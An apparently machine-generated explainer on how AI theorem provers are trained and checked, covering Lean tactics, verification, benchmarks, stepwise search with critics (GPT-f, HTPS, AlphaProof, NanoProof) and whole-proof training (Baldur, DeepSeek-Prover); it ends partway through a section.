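# Whole-proof generation and stepwise proving: how each supervises an AI theorem prover

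## What are a tactic, a proof state and a checked proof?

An AI theorem prover is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that writes mathematical proofs as code. A proof assistant, which is a program such as Lean, Rocq, Isabelle or Metamath, checks that code. A whole-proof prover writes a complete proof script and then gets one verdict on it from the proof assistant. The DeepSeek-Prover models mostly work this way. A stepwise prover proposes one proof step and gets back a description of what remains to prove before it proposes the next. OpenAI's GPT-f (2020) and Meta's HyperTree Proof Search are stepwise provers.

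During training, an overseer, which may be a person or a process, inspects the prover's work and decides what to reward. If the proof is checked only at the end, the overseer learns whether it holds and can reward the prover for a correct proof. If every step is checked, the overseer also sees the intermediate proof states, so it could reward good steps in a proof that the prover never finished. But it could also reward steps that don't help, because a valid step can leave the prover with a goal that can't be proved.

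### Goals and tactics

Most recent provers target Lean, where a statement is a type and a proof of the statement is a term (an expression) of that type. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (Mejari, Piga and Forgione, 2026) compares a real number ρ, which has type ℝ, to a proof h of ρ < 1, which has type "ρ < 1". A machine can therefore check a proof by checking that the term has the claimed type.

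Proof terms are tedious to write by hand, so people and AI provers mostly write tactics instead. A tactic is a command that turns the current goal into simpler goals, or closes it. A goal consists of the hypotheses available at that point and the conclusion still to prove, which Lean prints after the symbol ⊢. The list of all open goals is the proof state. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs*, a tactic either succeeds, leaving a possibly empty list of new goals, or fails because it cannot make progress. Most tactics act only on the first goal in the list. The tactic script is complete when the list is empty.

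### A proof in four tactics

*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a proof that if n ≤ m, then n + k ≤ m + k for natural numbers. The proof uses induction on k and is written in Lean 3, the predecessor of the current Lean 4. Here is the proof state after each tactic, in slightly tidied notation.

| Tactic just run | Goals that remain |
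|---|---|
| (none yet) | `h₀ : n ≤ m ⊢ n + k ≤ m + k` |
| `induction k` | `h₀ : n ≤ m ⊢ n + 0 ≤ m + 0` <br> `h₀ : n ≤ m, k_ih : n + k ≤ m + k ⊢ n + k + 1 ≤ m + k + 1` |
| `exact h₀` | `h₀ : n ≤ m, k_ih : n + k ≤ m + k ⊢ n + k + 1 ≤ m + k + 1` |
| `rw nat.succ_le_succ_iff` | `h₀ : n ≤ m, k_ih : n + k ≤ m + k ⊢ n + k ≤ m + k` |
| `exact k_ih` | no goals |

The first tactic splits the problem into the case k = 0 and the step from k to k + 1. For the step, Lean supplies the induction hypothesis, named `k_ih`. The tactic `exact` closes a goal using a fact that proves it. Since n + 0 is n by the definition of addition, `h₀` proves the first case. The tactic `rw` rewrites the remaining goal using a library theorem that one number is at most another exactly when the same holds after adding 1 to both. This removes the "+ 1" from each side, leaving the induction hypothesis as the goal.

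A stepwise prover would produce this proof in four exchanges. In *lean gym*, an interface that OpenAI's researchers used with Lean 3, the prover sends the number of a proof state and a tactic to run there. The reply contains the new state and a field for errors. The prover can return to an earlier state by using its number and try a different tactic.

A whole-proof prover submits the same four tactics as one script:

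```
theorem add_to_both (n m k : ℕ) (h₀ : n ≤ m) :
  n + k ≤ m + k :=
begin
  induction k,
  { exact h₀ },
  rw nat.succ_le_succ_iff,
  exact k_ih
end
```

Lean passes through the same proof states while it runs this script, but the prover wrote the last line without having seen any of them. It had to predict that a hypothesis called `k_ih` would exist by then, and that the rewrite would leave a goal of just that shape. *LeanTree* (Kripner, Šustr and Straka, 2025) calls whole-proof generation black-box and stepwise proving white-box. It says the main burden on whole-proof provers is that the model has to work out the evolving proof state itself as well as choose the steps. It adds that developers may then have to retrain the model when the proof assistant is upgraded.

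### The same proof with a wrong last line

If the prover writes `exact h₀` instead of `exact k_ih` as the last tactic, the tactic fails because `h₀` proves n ≤ m, while the goal at that point is n + k ≤ m + k.

In the stepwise regime, the first three replies are those in the table. The fourth is an error because the term has type n ≤ m instead of the expected n + k ≤ m + k. The proof state after the third tactic is unchanged, so the prover can try `exact k_ih` from there without repeating the first three tactics. An overseer who keeps the log can see the three accepted tactics, the rejected one, and the goal at which the attempt got stuck.

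In the whole-proof regime, Lean rejects the script and gives a reason. *A read-eval-print-loop for Lean 4*, the documentation of a widely used interface to Lean (REPL for short), shows that the reply to a faulty declaration includes a severity, the line and column where the error starts and ends, and the text of the type mismatch. The information about this mistake is therefore about as good as in the stepwise log, but the regimes differ in when it arrives and whether anybody uses it. If the overseer keeps only "accepted" or "rejected", this script, which is one word away from correct, gets the same mark as a page of gibberish.

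### Elaboration and the kernel

"Lean checks the proof" covers two separate operations, described in the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*. The distinction matters for judging what a check at each step establishes. Elaboration translates what the user wrote into Lean's much simpler core language and produces a proof term. Tactics run during elaboration, so the proof states and the type-mismatch error above come from this stage. The kernel, a small trusted program, then checks that the term has the type given by the theorem's statement.

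Tactics are ordinary programs and can have bugs. As long as the finished term goes to the kernel, a buggy tactic can do no worse than produce a confusing error message, but some tools have failed to send it. In April 2025 Kripner pointed out on the Lean community's chat that the REPL accepted a three-line "proof" of 1 = 0. Morrison (2025), in *request for help on the REPL*, explained that the interface sent whole declarations to the kernel but not proofs that a user had built tactic by tactic. Kripner and colleagues found that, because of this gap, their own stepwise prover had "proved" 12 miniF2F problems with incorrect proofs. The maintainers merged a fix within days, and the REPL now calls the kernel on proofs built tactic by tactic too.

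The kernel can't directly check an unfinished proof, because the proof's term has a hole for each open goal and the kernel rejects terms with holes. Lample and colleagues turned each hole into an assumed input so that they could call the kernel after every tactic. *lean gym* takes the simpler approach of calling the kernel only when no goals remain. It then confirms that the finished proof matches the original statement and does not use `sorry`, a placeholder that closes any goal without proving it. In many stepwise systems, then, "checked after every step" means that the elaborator ran the tactic without an error. That is weaker evidence than the kernel accepting the finished proof, so a stepwise prover needs the final kernel check just as much as a whole-proof prover does.

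### What the overseer can reward

An outcome reward depends only on whether the proof assistant accepts the finished proof. For example, the correct script above might receive 1 and the faulty one 0. A step reward, which many papers call a process reward, is given for an individual tactic, so the faulty script could still receive some reward for its first three tactics.

It is not obvious how much credit a tactic should earn when Lean accepts it. Acceptance guarantees that proving the new goals would prove the old one, but not that the new goals are provable. For example, the tactic `exfalso` replaces any goal with "False". Lean accepts it at the start of the running example because a proof of False would prove anything. But the only hypothesis, n ≤ m, is consistent, so no proof of False exists and the attempt cannot succeed. Lample and colleagues report that provers often generate tactics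 with unprovable subgoals, then waste search effort on them.

Tactics also vary widely in how much of a proof they complete. The running example follows from `h₀` by simple arithmetic, so a single call to `linarith`, a tactic for linear inequalities, would replace all four lines. In *MiniF2F*, Zheng, Han and Polu (2021) report that their prover showed that ab ≤ 1, given a² + b² = 2, with one call to the related tactic `nlinarith`, to which it supplied three well-chosen squares as hints. A reward of one point per accepted tactic would give the induction proof four times as many points as the `nlinarith` proof.

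In training, the policy is the model that proposes tactics or proofs. A critic, or value function, is a model that estimates how likely a goal is to be proved. A good critic would give the goal "False" in the last example a value near zero, even though Lean had accepted the tactic that led there.

Expert iteration trains a model in rounds, and the proofs it finds in each round become training data for the next. In 2022, OpenAI used this method on a stepwise Lean prover, giving it problems of graded difficulty without their proofs. After eight rounds, the prover solved 41.2% of the miniF2F benchmark, compared with the previous best of 29.3%.

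These results are usually reported as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a whole-proof prover, an attempt is normally one script, while for a stepwise prover it is an entire search. In the baseline experiments of Zheng and colleagues, a search could expand 128 proof states and try 16 tactics at each, so a single attempt could involve 2,048 tactics. Comparing pass@8 for the two kinds of prover therefore requires taking into account the budget for each attempt.

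### The benchmarks

Most of the scores come from three collections of formal problems. The oldest, miniF2F, has 488 statements, half for validation and half for testing. Zheng and colleagues built it from olympiad and school mathematics. Of the 244 test problems, 80 come from competitions, including 20 from the International Mathematical Olympiad and the rest from the American AMC and AIME contests. Another 130 come from MATH, a set of exercises in ordinary language, and 34 are custom additions. Algebra, number theory and inequalities dominate because geometry and combinatorics were hard to formalize. Where a problem asks for an answer, the formal statement generally includes it, so the prover only has to prove that it is right, which is sometimes much easier.

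In 2021 GPT-f solved 29.2% of the test problems at pass@8 in Lean. The same method solved 1.6% in Metamath, which has no high-level tactics and where even simple exercises can take hundreds of steps. A baseline that tried a fixed list of Lean tactics, with no learning, solved 18.0%, so much of the early scores came from Lean's automation. The benchmark is now nearly solved. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists ByteDance's Seed-Prover as solving 243 of the 244 problems in July 2025. The benchmark is still useful for comparing smaller provers on equal budgets, but it no longer separates the strongest ones.

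*Compile to Compress* (2026) describes ProofNet as 371 problems from undergraduate textbooks in real and complex analysis, linear algebra, abstract algebra and topology. The original is in Lean 3, but researchers mostly use a Lean 4 translation. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that the translation has 185 problems for validation and 186 for testing.

PutnamBench draws on the William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition, a North American contest for undergraduates in which the median score is typically zero. *PutnamBench* (2024) started with 640 problems in Lean 4, and the University of Texas at Austin's *PutnamBench* page now gives 672. Together, the first provers tested on it solved less than 1% of the problems. By August 25, 2026, Aleph Prover had solved all 672, according to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026). It averaged 2,538 calls to Lean and about $74 per problem.

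On the way, Aleph Prover identified 28 problems whose formal statement did not match the English one, and PutnamBench's maintainers accepted all 28 corrections. The kernel cannot catch such mismatches because it checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement says what the problem's author meant. The other two collections have the same weakness. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) cites a ProofNet exercise from a linear algebra textbook whose Lean version leaves out the book's assumption that a space is finite-dimensional. It also counts at least five versions of miniF2F in circulation and notes that papers often do not specify which one they used.

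Such errors can raise or lower scores. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) introduced hand-corrected versions of that benchmark. Leading provers did markedly worse on problems that the old version had oversimplified, and better on those that its errors had made unprovable. A gap of a point or two between provers from different papers may therefore reflect differences in the problem files as much as differences in the provers.

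## How do stepwise provers search and learn?

A stepwise prover sees the proof state after each tactic, so it can keep many partial proofs open at once and abandon unpromising ones. It needs a rule for choosing which goal to work on next, and its developers need a rule for choosing which of the thousands of attempted tactics should become training data after the search. GPT-f set the pattern for both in 2020, and later systems mostly changed one rule or the other. Current provers score far higher than those from before 2025, but the earlier experiments include some of the most direct tests of which steps are worth rewarding.

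### GPT-f's search loop

*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) introduced GPT-f, a prover for Metamath. Every step of a Metamath proof applies an axiom or an earlier theorem and substitutes expressions for its variables. To prove 3 + 2 = 5, for example, the prover can use the transitivity of equality, but it then has to choose the middle term. If it chooses 4 + 1, the remaining subgoals are 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5, the second of which is the definition of 5. A mechanical procedure would struggle to find 4 + 1 because it appears nowhere in the original goal. Polu and Sutskever hoped a language model could supply such terms.

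The policy was trained on proof steps from Metamath's main library, which holds about 38,000 proofs. Given a goal, the policy writes a tactic, and then a search runs.

1. The queue of open goals starts with the theorem itself.
2. The program takes the goal with the highest score from the queue and samples 32 tactics for it.
3. It removes duplicates, runs the rest in a Metamath verifier, and adds the subgoals from each valid tactic to the queue.
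4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has proved the theorem or expanded 128 goals.

A goal's score is the sum of the log-probabilities that the policy assigned to the tactics leading to it. Suppose the prover reached one goal through two tactics with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, and another through a single tactic with probability 0.15. The first path has a combined probability of 0.1, so the search expands the second goal first. Each extra tactic can only lower the score, so the search favors breadth over depth. Sibling subgoals, which come from the same tactic, share a score.

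### A critic trained on search outcomes

The log-probability score measures how likely the policy was to write the steps so far, but it does not directly measure whether the remaining goal is provable. Polu and Sutskever therefore also trained the same network to predict whether a search would prove a given goal. After a round of searches on the training theorems, they labeled each goal that had come up P if the search had proved it and N if it had not, and the network learned to predict this label from the goal. The probability it gave to P served as an estimate, f(g), of the chance that the prover can prove goal g.

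The search used these estimates in place of the log-probabilities. The value of a goal is the product of the estimates for that goal and all its siblings:

V(g) = ∏ f(g′), where g′ runs over g and its siblings.

The formula multiplies the subgoals' estimates because a tactic is only useful if the prover can prove every subgoal it creates. If a tactic leaves one subgoal with an estimate of 0.9 and another with 0.2, both get the value 0.18. The prover then doesn't waste effort on the easy subgoal when it probably can't prove the other.

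Polu and Sutskever ran two rounds of searching, labelling and retraining. They compared this with a version that added newly found proofs to the policy's training data but had no critic. They tested both on about 1,000 held-out theorems, with four searches per theorem.

| Model | Before the rounds | After two rounds, no critic | After two rounds, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 34.79% | 38.34% | 40.70% |
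| 774 million parameters ("700m") | 42.56% | 43.15% | 47.21% |

For the larger model, nearly all of the improvement came from the critic. The new proofs alone added little, perhaps because the library already contained a human proof of every training theorem. But no library of finished proofs could provide the information in the failed branches. With more search (256 expansions and 32 attempts per theorem), the larger model proved 56.22% of a separate test set, compared with 21.16% for the previous best Metamath system.

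### Why the negative labels are noisy

The label N means only that the search did not prove the goal within its budget. A search can generate thousands of subgoals but expands only 128, so a goal could receive an N even if the prover never tried a tactic on it. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that the negative examples in their own version of the method may include provable goals that the search did not prioritize. Positive labels do not have this problem because each one comes with a proof.

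The errors could also reinforce themselves. If a critic scores some type of goal too low, the search goes elsewhere, those goals stay unproved, and the next round of labels reinforces the low score. Polu and Sutskever partly guarded against this when training GPT-f by keeping the positive label whenever a goal had both. They also stopped training early because they had found that overfitting badly damaged the loop. They hypothesized that an overfitted model explores too little.

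### HyperTree Proof Search

Meta's HyperTree Proof Search (HTPS) of 2022 changed both the search and the labels. Lample and colleagues adapted the tree search of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. A player in those games needs one good reply to whatever the opponent does, whereas a prover that finds one good tactic for a goal must then prove all the subgoals the tactic leaves. HTPS therefore works on whole proof outlines instead of single goals, repeating three phases.

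**Selection.** Starting from the theorem, the search picks one tactic for each goal and follows all of its subgoals, until every branch ends in a goal that is already solved or one that it has not yet expanded. If the prover could close the unexpanded goals, it would have a complete proof. GPT-f's queue, by comparison, can jump from one partial proof to another without finishing either. In Metamath and Lean, HTPS picks the tactic t at goal g that maximizes

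Q(g,t) + c · P(t|g) · √(total visits to g) / (1 + visits to t at g).

Here Q is the tactic's average value over earlier rounds, P is the probability the policy gives it, and c is a constant that sets the balance between them. The second term favours tactics with a high P that the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as visits to a tactic accumulate, so the search comes to rely more on Q.

**Expansion.** The policy proposes tactics for each unexpanded goal in the outline, and the proof assistant runs them. A goal counts as solved if some tactic closes it or leaves only solved subgoals. It counts as invalid if every sampled tactic either fails or leads to an invalid goal. Like GPT-f's N, the "invalid" label depends on which tactics the prover sampled, but it is better founded because the prover has at least tried the goal.

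**Back-propagation.** Solved goals get the value 1, invalid goals get 0, and the critic estimates the rest. The value of a parent goal is the product of the values of its subgoals. Suppose theorem g splits into g₀ and g₁, then g₀ splits into g₂ and g₃, while a tactic turns g₁ into g₄. The search has solved g₂, and the critic gives 0.1 for g₃ and 0.5 for g₄. Then:

- v(g₀) = v(g₂) × v(g₃) = 1 × 0.1 = 0.1
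- v(g₁) = v(g₄) = 0.5
- v(g) = v(g₀) × v(g₁) = 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

The search adds 0.05 to the running total for the tactic it chose at g and one to that tactic's visit count. If the next outline through the same tactic has value 0.25, the tactic's average Q becomes 0.15. Lample and colleagues treat the subgoals as independent for simplicity, which will understate the odds when one idea would settle several subgoals at once.

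HTPS also retrained more often. GPT-f finished a full round of searches before each update, while the HTPS provers fetched a new model every five minutes. Lample and colleagues found that frequent updates gave better results than slower schedules. On Metamath's validation theorems, a policy trained only on human proofs solved 65.4% with the new search. Training on the prover's own searches raised the share solved at least once to 82.6%.

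### Which steps were worth learning from

A finished HTPS search leaves a large graph of goals and tactics, and it is not obvious which tactics the policy should imitate. Lample and colleagues tested five ways to choose them, mostly on Metamath and on Equations, a simple environment they had written for proving identities and inequalities. The test problems in Equations were 160 identities from ordinary mathematics, such as cosh(3x) = 4cosh(x)³ − 3cosh(x). The prover had no proofs of these identities to learn from.

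A "minimal" proof in the table is the one with the fewest steps. (In Lean, HTPS used the least computing time instead.)

| Tactics used to train the policy | Equations | Metamath validation | Metamath test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal proofs of every solved goal | 78.1% | 65.0% | 58.8% |
| Minimal proofs of the theorem only | 71.3% | 68.6% | 57.4% |
| All proofs of every solved goal | 40.6% | 61.2% | 57.2% |
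| All proofs of the theorem only | 37.5% | 57.4% | 54.8% |
| High-scoring tactics at all well-visited goals, solved or not | 37.5% | 51.6% | 54.4% |

In the best setup on Equations, the prover trained only on the shortest known proof of each solved goal and solved 125 of the 160 identities. When it trained on every proof of the same goals, it solved 65. A roundabout proof is correct and all its tactics are valid, but a policy that imitates it becomes more likely to take the same detours. An overseer who rewarded every tactic on any successful proof would be using the less effective training signal.

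The last row uses AlphaZero's method, which learns from the moves its search rated highly, whether or not they led to a win. This method did worst, or tied for worst, in all three columns. Scoring well during the search is therefore a weaker reason to reward a step than appearing in a finished proof.

The evidence is mixed on whether a prover should also learn from subgoals that it solved but did not need for the theorem. Training on them helped on Equations and slightly on Metamath's test theorems, but hurt on Metamath's validation theorems. If this training does help, that is an advantage of recording intermediate goals, since the proof of a subgoal is correct even if the theorem's proof does not use it.

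The differences are much smaller on the Metamath test set, where the best and worst rows differ by only 4.4 points. The prover practised on the Equations identities and the validation theorems during training, but not on the test theorems. The choice of steps thus mattered most for problems that the prover attempted repeatedly, where it could build on its own earlier proofs.

Another experiment compared three ways of guiding the search. HTPS's usual critic learned from "soft" labels: 1 for solved goals, 0 for invalid ones, and for the rest, the average value the search had found for the best tactic. Its training data left out unsolved goals that the search had rarely visited. A "hard" critic learned from GPT-f's labels, which are 0 for every unsolved goal. The third version had no critic and gave every open goal a value of 0.5, which still favours outlines with fewer open goals.

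| | Soft critic | Hard critic | No critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 78.1% | 63.1% | 65.6% |
| Metamath validation | 68.6% | 67.6% | 64.8% |
| Metamath test | 57.4% | 57.4% | 52.2% |

On Equations, the hard critic did worse than no critic (63.1% against 65.6%), which Lample and colleagues attribute to overly pessimistic labels. But that gap is only four identities out of 160, and on Metamath the hard critic was nearly as good as the soft one. The 15-point gap between soft and hard labels on Equations is the stronger finding. All of the starting identities there are true, so many of the goals that the search left open were probably provable, and labeling those 0 would have been wrong. A reward for "progress" has the same weakness if it penalizes every step that didn't lead to a proof in time.

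### Counting the steps that remain

Polu and colleagues, whose prover achieved OpenAI's 41.2% on miniF2F, made their critic more informative by training it to predict the size of a goal's proof rather than only whether the search would prove the goal. It sorted goals into 11 buckets. Bucket 0 was for goals the search had not proved, bucket 1 for proofs of more than 20 tactics, and buckets 2 to 10 for progressively shorter proofs. A goal's value was the average bucket number, weighted by the critic's probabilities and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The search therefore prioritized goals that seemed close to the end of a proof.

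This improved the results only slightly. On held-out theorems from Mathlib, Lean's main library, a single search per theorem proved 56.3% with the new labels and 55.6% with GPT-f's. On the miniF2F validation problems, it proved 28.5% and 28.3%, respectively. The new labels distinguished more precisely among proved goals, but unproved goals still went into bucket 0 whether or not they were provable, so their labels were as noisy as before.

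Having a critic at all made a larger difference on Mathlib, but not on miniF2F. The initial policy, without a critic, proved 46.7% of Mathlib theorems, about ten points less than the retrained model with one. On miniF2F it solved 28.4%, practically the same as the retrained model. The critic was trained on searches for proofs of library theorems, and what it learned did not transfer to competition problems.

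AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, takes step counting further. It receives a reward of −1 for every tactic, so shorter proofs earn more (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). When a tactic splits a goal, only the longest branch counts towards the return. Suppose one tactic splits a theorem into subgoals that need 2 and 5 further tactics. The return is −6, with −1 for the split and −5 for the longer branch, whereas counting every tactic would give −8. If another tactic splits the theorem into two subgoals that need 4 tactics each, the return is −5, even though the whole proof uses 9 tactics. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule because it encourages the prover to split a problem into parts of equal difficulty.

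The critic learns to predict this return, which amounts to the number of tactics left on the longest branch. HTPS's product falls with every additional uncertain subgoal, whereas under AlphaProof's rule an extra subgoal lowers the return only if its proof is longer than any already there.

*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) uses nearly the same signal in a much smaller, fully open system. The reward is minus the depth of the finished proof tree, and the critic predicts the depth remaining below each goal. NanoProof stores only successful proofs for training. This avoids GPT-f's false negatives, because no goal gets a bad label merely for being left unproved. But the critic also gets no direct examples of dead ends, since an unprovable goal has no remaining depth to predict, so it can only extrapolate from goals that were easy or hard to finish.

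### Ranking goals instead of labelling them

Another response to noisy labels is to ask the critic only for comparisons. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *InternLM2.5-StepProver*, trained their critic on pairs of proof states, much as developers train a chatbot's reward model on pairs of answers. The pairs came from two places:

- **Along a successful proof**, the state nearer the end should score higher than the state nearer the start. A proof with n states gives n(n − 1)/2 such pairs.
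- **Between siblings**, which here means states that different tactics produced from the same parent, the state on the successful proof should score higher than a state that led to no proof.

Labeling a sibling state worse is a weaker claim than labeling it unprovable, so the label does less damage if the sibling is provable but was never explored. The label can still be wrong, since the unexplored sibling might have a shorter proof. The pairs along the proof are also flawed, because they treat every accepted tactic on a successful path as progress, including any that contributed nothing.

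With 256 search passes per problem, the prover solved 59.4% of miniF2F's test problems when it ranked states only by the policy's log-probabilities, and 65.9% when it used the critic for half of the passes. Going from 64 passes to 256 added 0.2 points without the critic and 2.1 points with it. Wu and colleagues did not report a score for the critic alone, so some of the gain may come from mixing two search methods that fail on different problems.

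The critic mainly led the search to deeper proofs. Counting only the shortest proof found for each problem, the average proof had 1.66 tactics when log-probabilities guided the search and 4.44 when the critic did. Log-probabilities bias the search toward breadth, as they did in GPT-f's queue, because summing them penalizes every additional step. Wu and colleagues found that averaging them seldom led to deep proofs either. They also admit that they had no stable way to measure how good a critic was, which made the critic hard to improve.

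### Learning depends on problems within reach

Most of these systems take the policy's new training data from successful searches, so a prover learns little from problems it can't solve. Wu and colleagues used 21,364 CPU-days on a large collection of Lean problems, and only 1.5% of that time went to the 17% of problems that their prover proved or disproved. The share was this low even though they saved computation by searching briefly at first, raising the search limit for the problems that remained, and later using the critic to drop the half of the unsolved problems that looked least promising.

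Polu and colleagues showed in 2022 why the mix of difficulties matters. They generated 5,600 inequalities of graded difficulty, without proofs for the hard ones, and compared expert iteration with running more searches from a fixed model. Expert iteration solved six problems at the highest difficulty level, while the fixed model solved none because it never learned from the proofs of easier problems. They left failed searches out of the training data because they contained only negative labels and no proof for the policy to imitate.

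AlphaProof applied the same principle on a far larger scale. A language model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Many of these could be bad translations, but each is still a well-defined statement that the prover can try to prove or disprove. A scheduler randomly assigned one task or the other. A successful disproof provides checked evidence that a statement is false, which GPT-f's N could not. This evidence applies only to whole statements, not to the subgoals inside a search.

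Disproofs were also useful at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, where several problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. Another model generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. It then solved three of the five non-geometry problems. Each took two to three days, during which AlphaProof trained on variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions. AlphaProof can learn from the variants it solves even while it still fails on the original problem.

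The version reported in 2025 solved 27.9% of a held-out set of Putnam problems with two minutes of search on one of Google's AI chips. Searching for twelve chip-hours per problem raised this to 39.4%, and training on variants for 500 chip-days per problem raised it to 56.1%. The main training run had already used about 80,000 chip-days. That training let later searches solve more problems with less compute. The final model solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with only 300 search steps, while earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more steps.

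### Cleaning up successful proofs

BFS-Prover-V2, from ByteDance, returns to a best-first search that relies on the policy's own probabilities, corrected for proof length, and has no learned critic (Xin, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search...*). Each expansion samples only three tactics. The reward is +1 for each state-tactic pair on a successful proof and 0 for all others.

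Xin and colleagues use these rewards as a filter, so only pairs with a reward of 1 become training examples. If the prover instead maximized the sum of the rewards, it would favour long proofs, since eight tactics would earn four times as much as two. Filtering avoids this incentive to add steps, but it doesn't identify unnecessary ones, which is the problem seen in the HTPS experiments.

They deal with this by filtering again, discarding successful tactics to which the policy assigned a very high or very low probability. Very probable tactics are mostly obvious steps that teach the policy nothing new. Xin and colleagues found that very improbable ones were often clumsy, such as a powerful tactic with many needless arguments where a simple one would have worked.

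When progress stalls, Xin and colleagues use the current prover to solve all the earlier problems again, which often produces shorter and more direct proofs. They filter these more aggressively and train a fresh copy of the base model on the result. The new model starts out worse than the old one but overtakes it within a few rounds. They attribute this to renewed exploration, because the old model had settled into patterns that kept it from finding new kinds of proof. Since each reset combines better proofs, stricter filtering and a fresh start, the results don't show how much each contributed.

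The 32-billion-parameter version of BFS-Prover-V2 solved 86.1% of miniF2F's test problems, or 95.1% when a general-purpose model suggested intermediate lemmas. GPT-f, HTPS and InternLM2.5-StepProver all did better with a critic than without one. BFS-Prover-V2's score doesn't show that critics are unnecessary, because it combined a much larger policy with about 3 million training problems and has no matching version with a critic. Kripner and Straka point out that the evidence for simple best-first search comes from provers with large pretrained policies that treat all the open goals as a single state. It may not apply to systems such as HTPS, AlphaProof and NanoProof, which search independent goals separately.

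After finding a proof, NanoProof checks whether each step was needed. It deletes a tactic, applies the next one to the earlier goal, and reruns the affected part of the proof. If the proof still works, the deleted tactic was redundant, and NanoProof repeats the process on the shortened proof. In the induction proof of n + k ≤ m + k, for example, it would remove a step that merely copied `h₀` under a new name but keep `induction k`. In one representative training run, this shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic, so rewarding every tactic on a successful path would have rewarded useless steps in more than half of those proofs.

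NanoProof also rejects tactics that lead back to a goal already on the same path. In a representative run, these made up 18% of otherwise valid tactics. A reward based only on acceptance by Lean would have counted them as progress. NanoProof solved 50.8% of miniF2F's test problems with 16 attempts each, using roughly one-ninetieth of the computation that HTPS used. Kripner and Straka lacked the resources to test the system with and without pruning, so they don't know how much pruning contributed to that score.

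## How do whole-proof provers learn from one verdict?

A stepwise search labels many of the goals it generates, though the labels can be noisy. For a whole-proof prover, developers may record only whether the proof assistant accepted the finished script. They can train on that verdict by expert iteration, which discards rejected scripts, or by reinforcement learning, which uses them to make the model less likely to write them again. Like stepwise provers, whole-proof provers learn little from problems they can't solve, so developers have put much of their effort into finding or making problems of the right difficulty.

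### Baldur: imitation without a reward

In *Baldur* (2023), First, Ringer and colleagues showed that a language model could write whole Isabelle proofs about as successfully as earlier provers found them by stepwise search. They fine-tuned Minerva, a model trained on mathematical text, to produce a human-written proof from only the theorem's statement. Existing datasets paired each proof step with a proof state, so the team joined the steps of each proof back together and dropped the states, which made up most of the text.

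They argue that this loses little in Isabelle, where people usually write the intermediate claims into the proof. In Coq (now called Rocq), a reader often can't follow a proof without seeing the states. The Lean script for n + k ≤ m + k has the same problem, since the line `exact k_ih` doesn't show which goal it closes.

To prove a new theorem, Baldur samples 16 or 64 scripts and Isabelle checks them all. The theorem counts as proved if Isabelle accepts any script that doesn't use `sorry` or the similar command `oops`. One test theorem stated that if f(0) = 0 and f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), then applying f to a sum over a set gives the same result as summing the values of f. The human proof handles finite and infinite sets separately, while Baldur's two-line proof uses an induction rule that covers both cases.

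The 8-billion-parameter model proved 34.8% of 6,336 test theorems with 16 samples per theorem and 40.7% with 64. An earlier stepwise search with a language model had proved 39.0%. When the input also included the lines before the theorem in its source file, Baldur's score with 64 samples rose to 47.5%, partly because the model copied and adapted nearby proofs. The comparison with stepwise search is loose, because Baldur used a larger model and Minerva's training data may have included some of the test proofs.

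Baldur's proof generator learned by imitating proofs written by people. Isabelle's verdict was used only to score it at test time, never as a reward in training, so the supply of human proofs limited what it could learn.

### DeepSeek-Prover: training on what Lean accepts

In *DeepSeek-Prover*, Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024) removed that limit by having the model produce its own training proofs. Their system, now known as V1, ran the following loop.

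1. The model translated problems from ordinary language into Lean statements. The team had collected 869,659 problems from online exercises, exams and competitions.
2. The model graded the statements, and the team dropped those in the two lowest grades. It also tried to prove "False" from each statement's hypotheses. If it succeeded, the hypotheses contradicted each other and the team discarded the statement.
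3. For each remaining statement, the model sampled whole scripts for the statement and for its negation, until Lean accepted a proof of one or the other.
4. The accepted proofs became training data for the next version of the model, which started again from step 1.

The test for contradictions is needed because Lean accepts a valid proof even when the statement's assumptions lead to a contradiction. One machine-translated statement assumed that every complex number z satisfies z² = −1. Setting z = 1 gives 1 = −1, from which any conclusion follows. Without the test, the prover would learn from a worthless proof of this statement.

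At least 20% of the 712,073 statements left after this filtering were false. Searching for proofs of a statement and its negation at the same time stopped the prover from wasting its whole budget on false statements. The proof of a negation was also a valid training example, so a bad translation could still be useful.

In V1, the model generated complete scripts and Lean checked each one at the end. Only accepted scripts were added to the training set, so rejected scripts had no effect on the model. With 128 attempts per problem, the score on miniF2F's test problems rose from 34.0% at the start of the loop to 39.3%, 41.4%, 45.1% and 46.3% over four iterations.

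The gains shrank as the data grew. In a separate experiment, a model trained on 1 million of the synthetic proofs solved 38.1% of the test problems, and one trained on all 8 million solved 40.2%. Sampling more scripts from the finished prover also helped little. With 64 attempts per problem it solved 46.3%, and with 65,536 it solved 50.0%. Many of the remaining problems were too hard for the prover.

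Goedel-Prover (2025) applied the same approach to a larger collection of translated problems. According to *Bourbaki* (2025), Goedel-Prover's developers trained a series of provers, each of which learned from the proofs earlier provers had found and then attempted more of the problems.

### DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5: learning from rejected scripts

In *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024) kept expert iteration and added a reinforcement learning stage. They first addressed how errors compound in whole-proof generation when the model can't see the proof state. A prover that gets each tactic right 95% of the time will write a correct 20-tactic script only about 36% of the time. They therefore added comments to the training proofs. Some explained the plan in ordinary language, and others gave the proof state after a tactic, which the model learned to predict.

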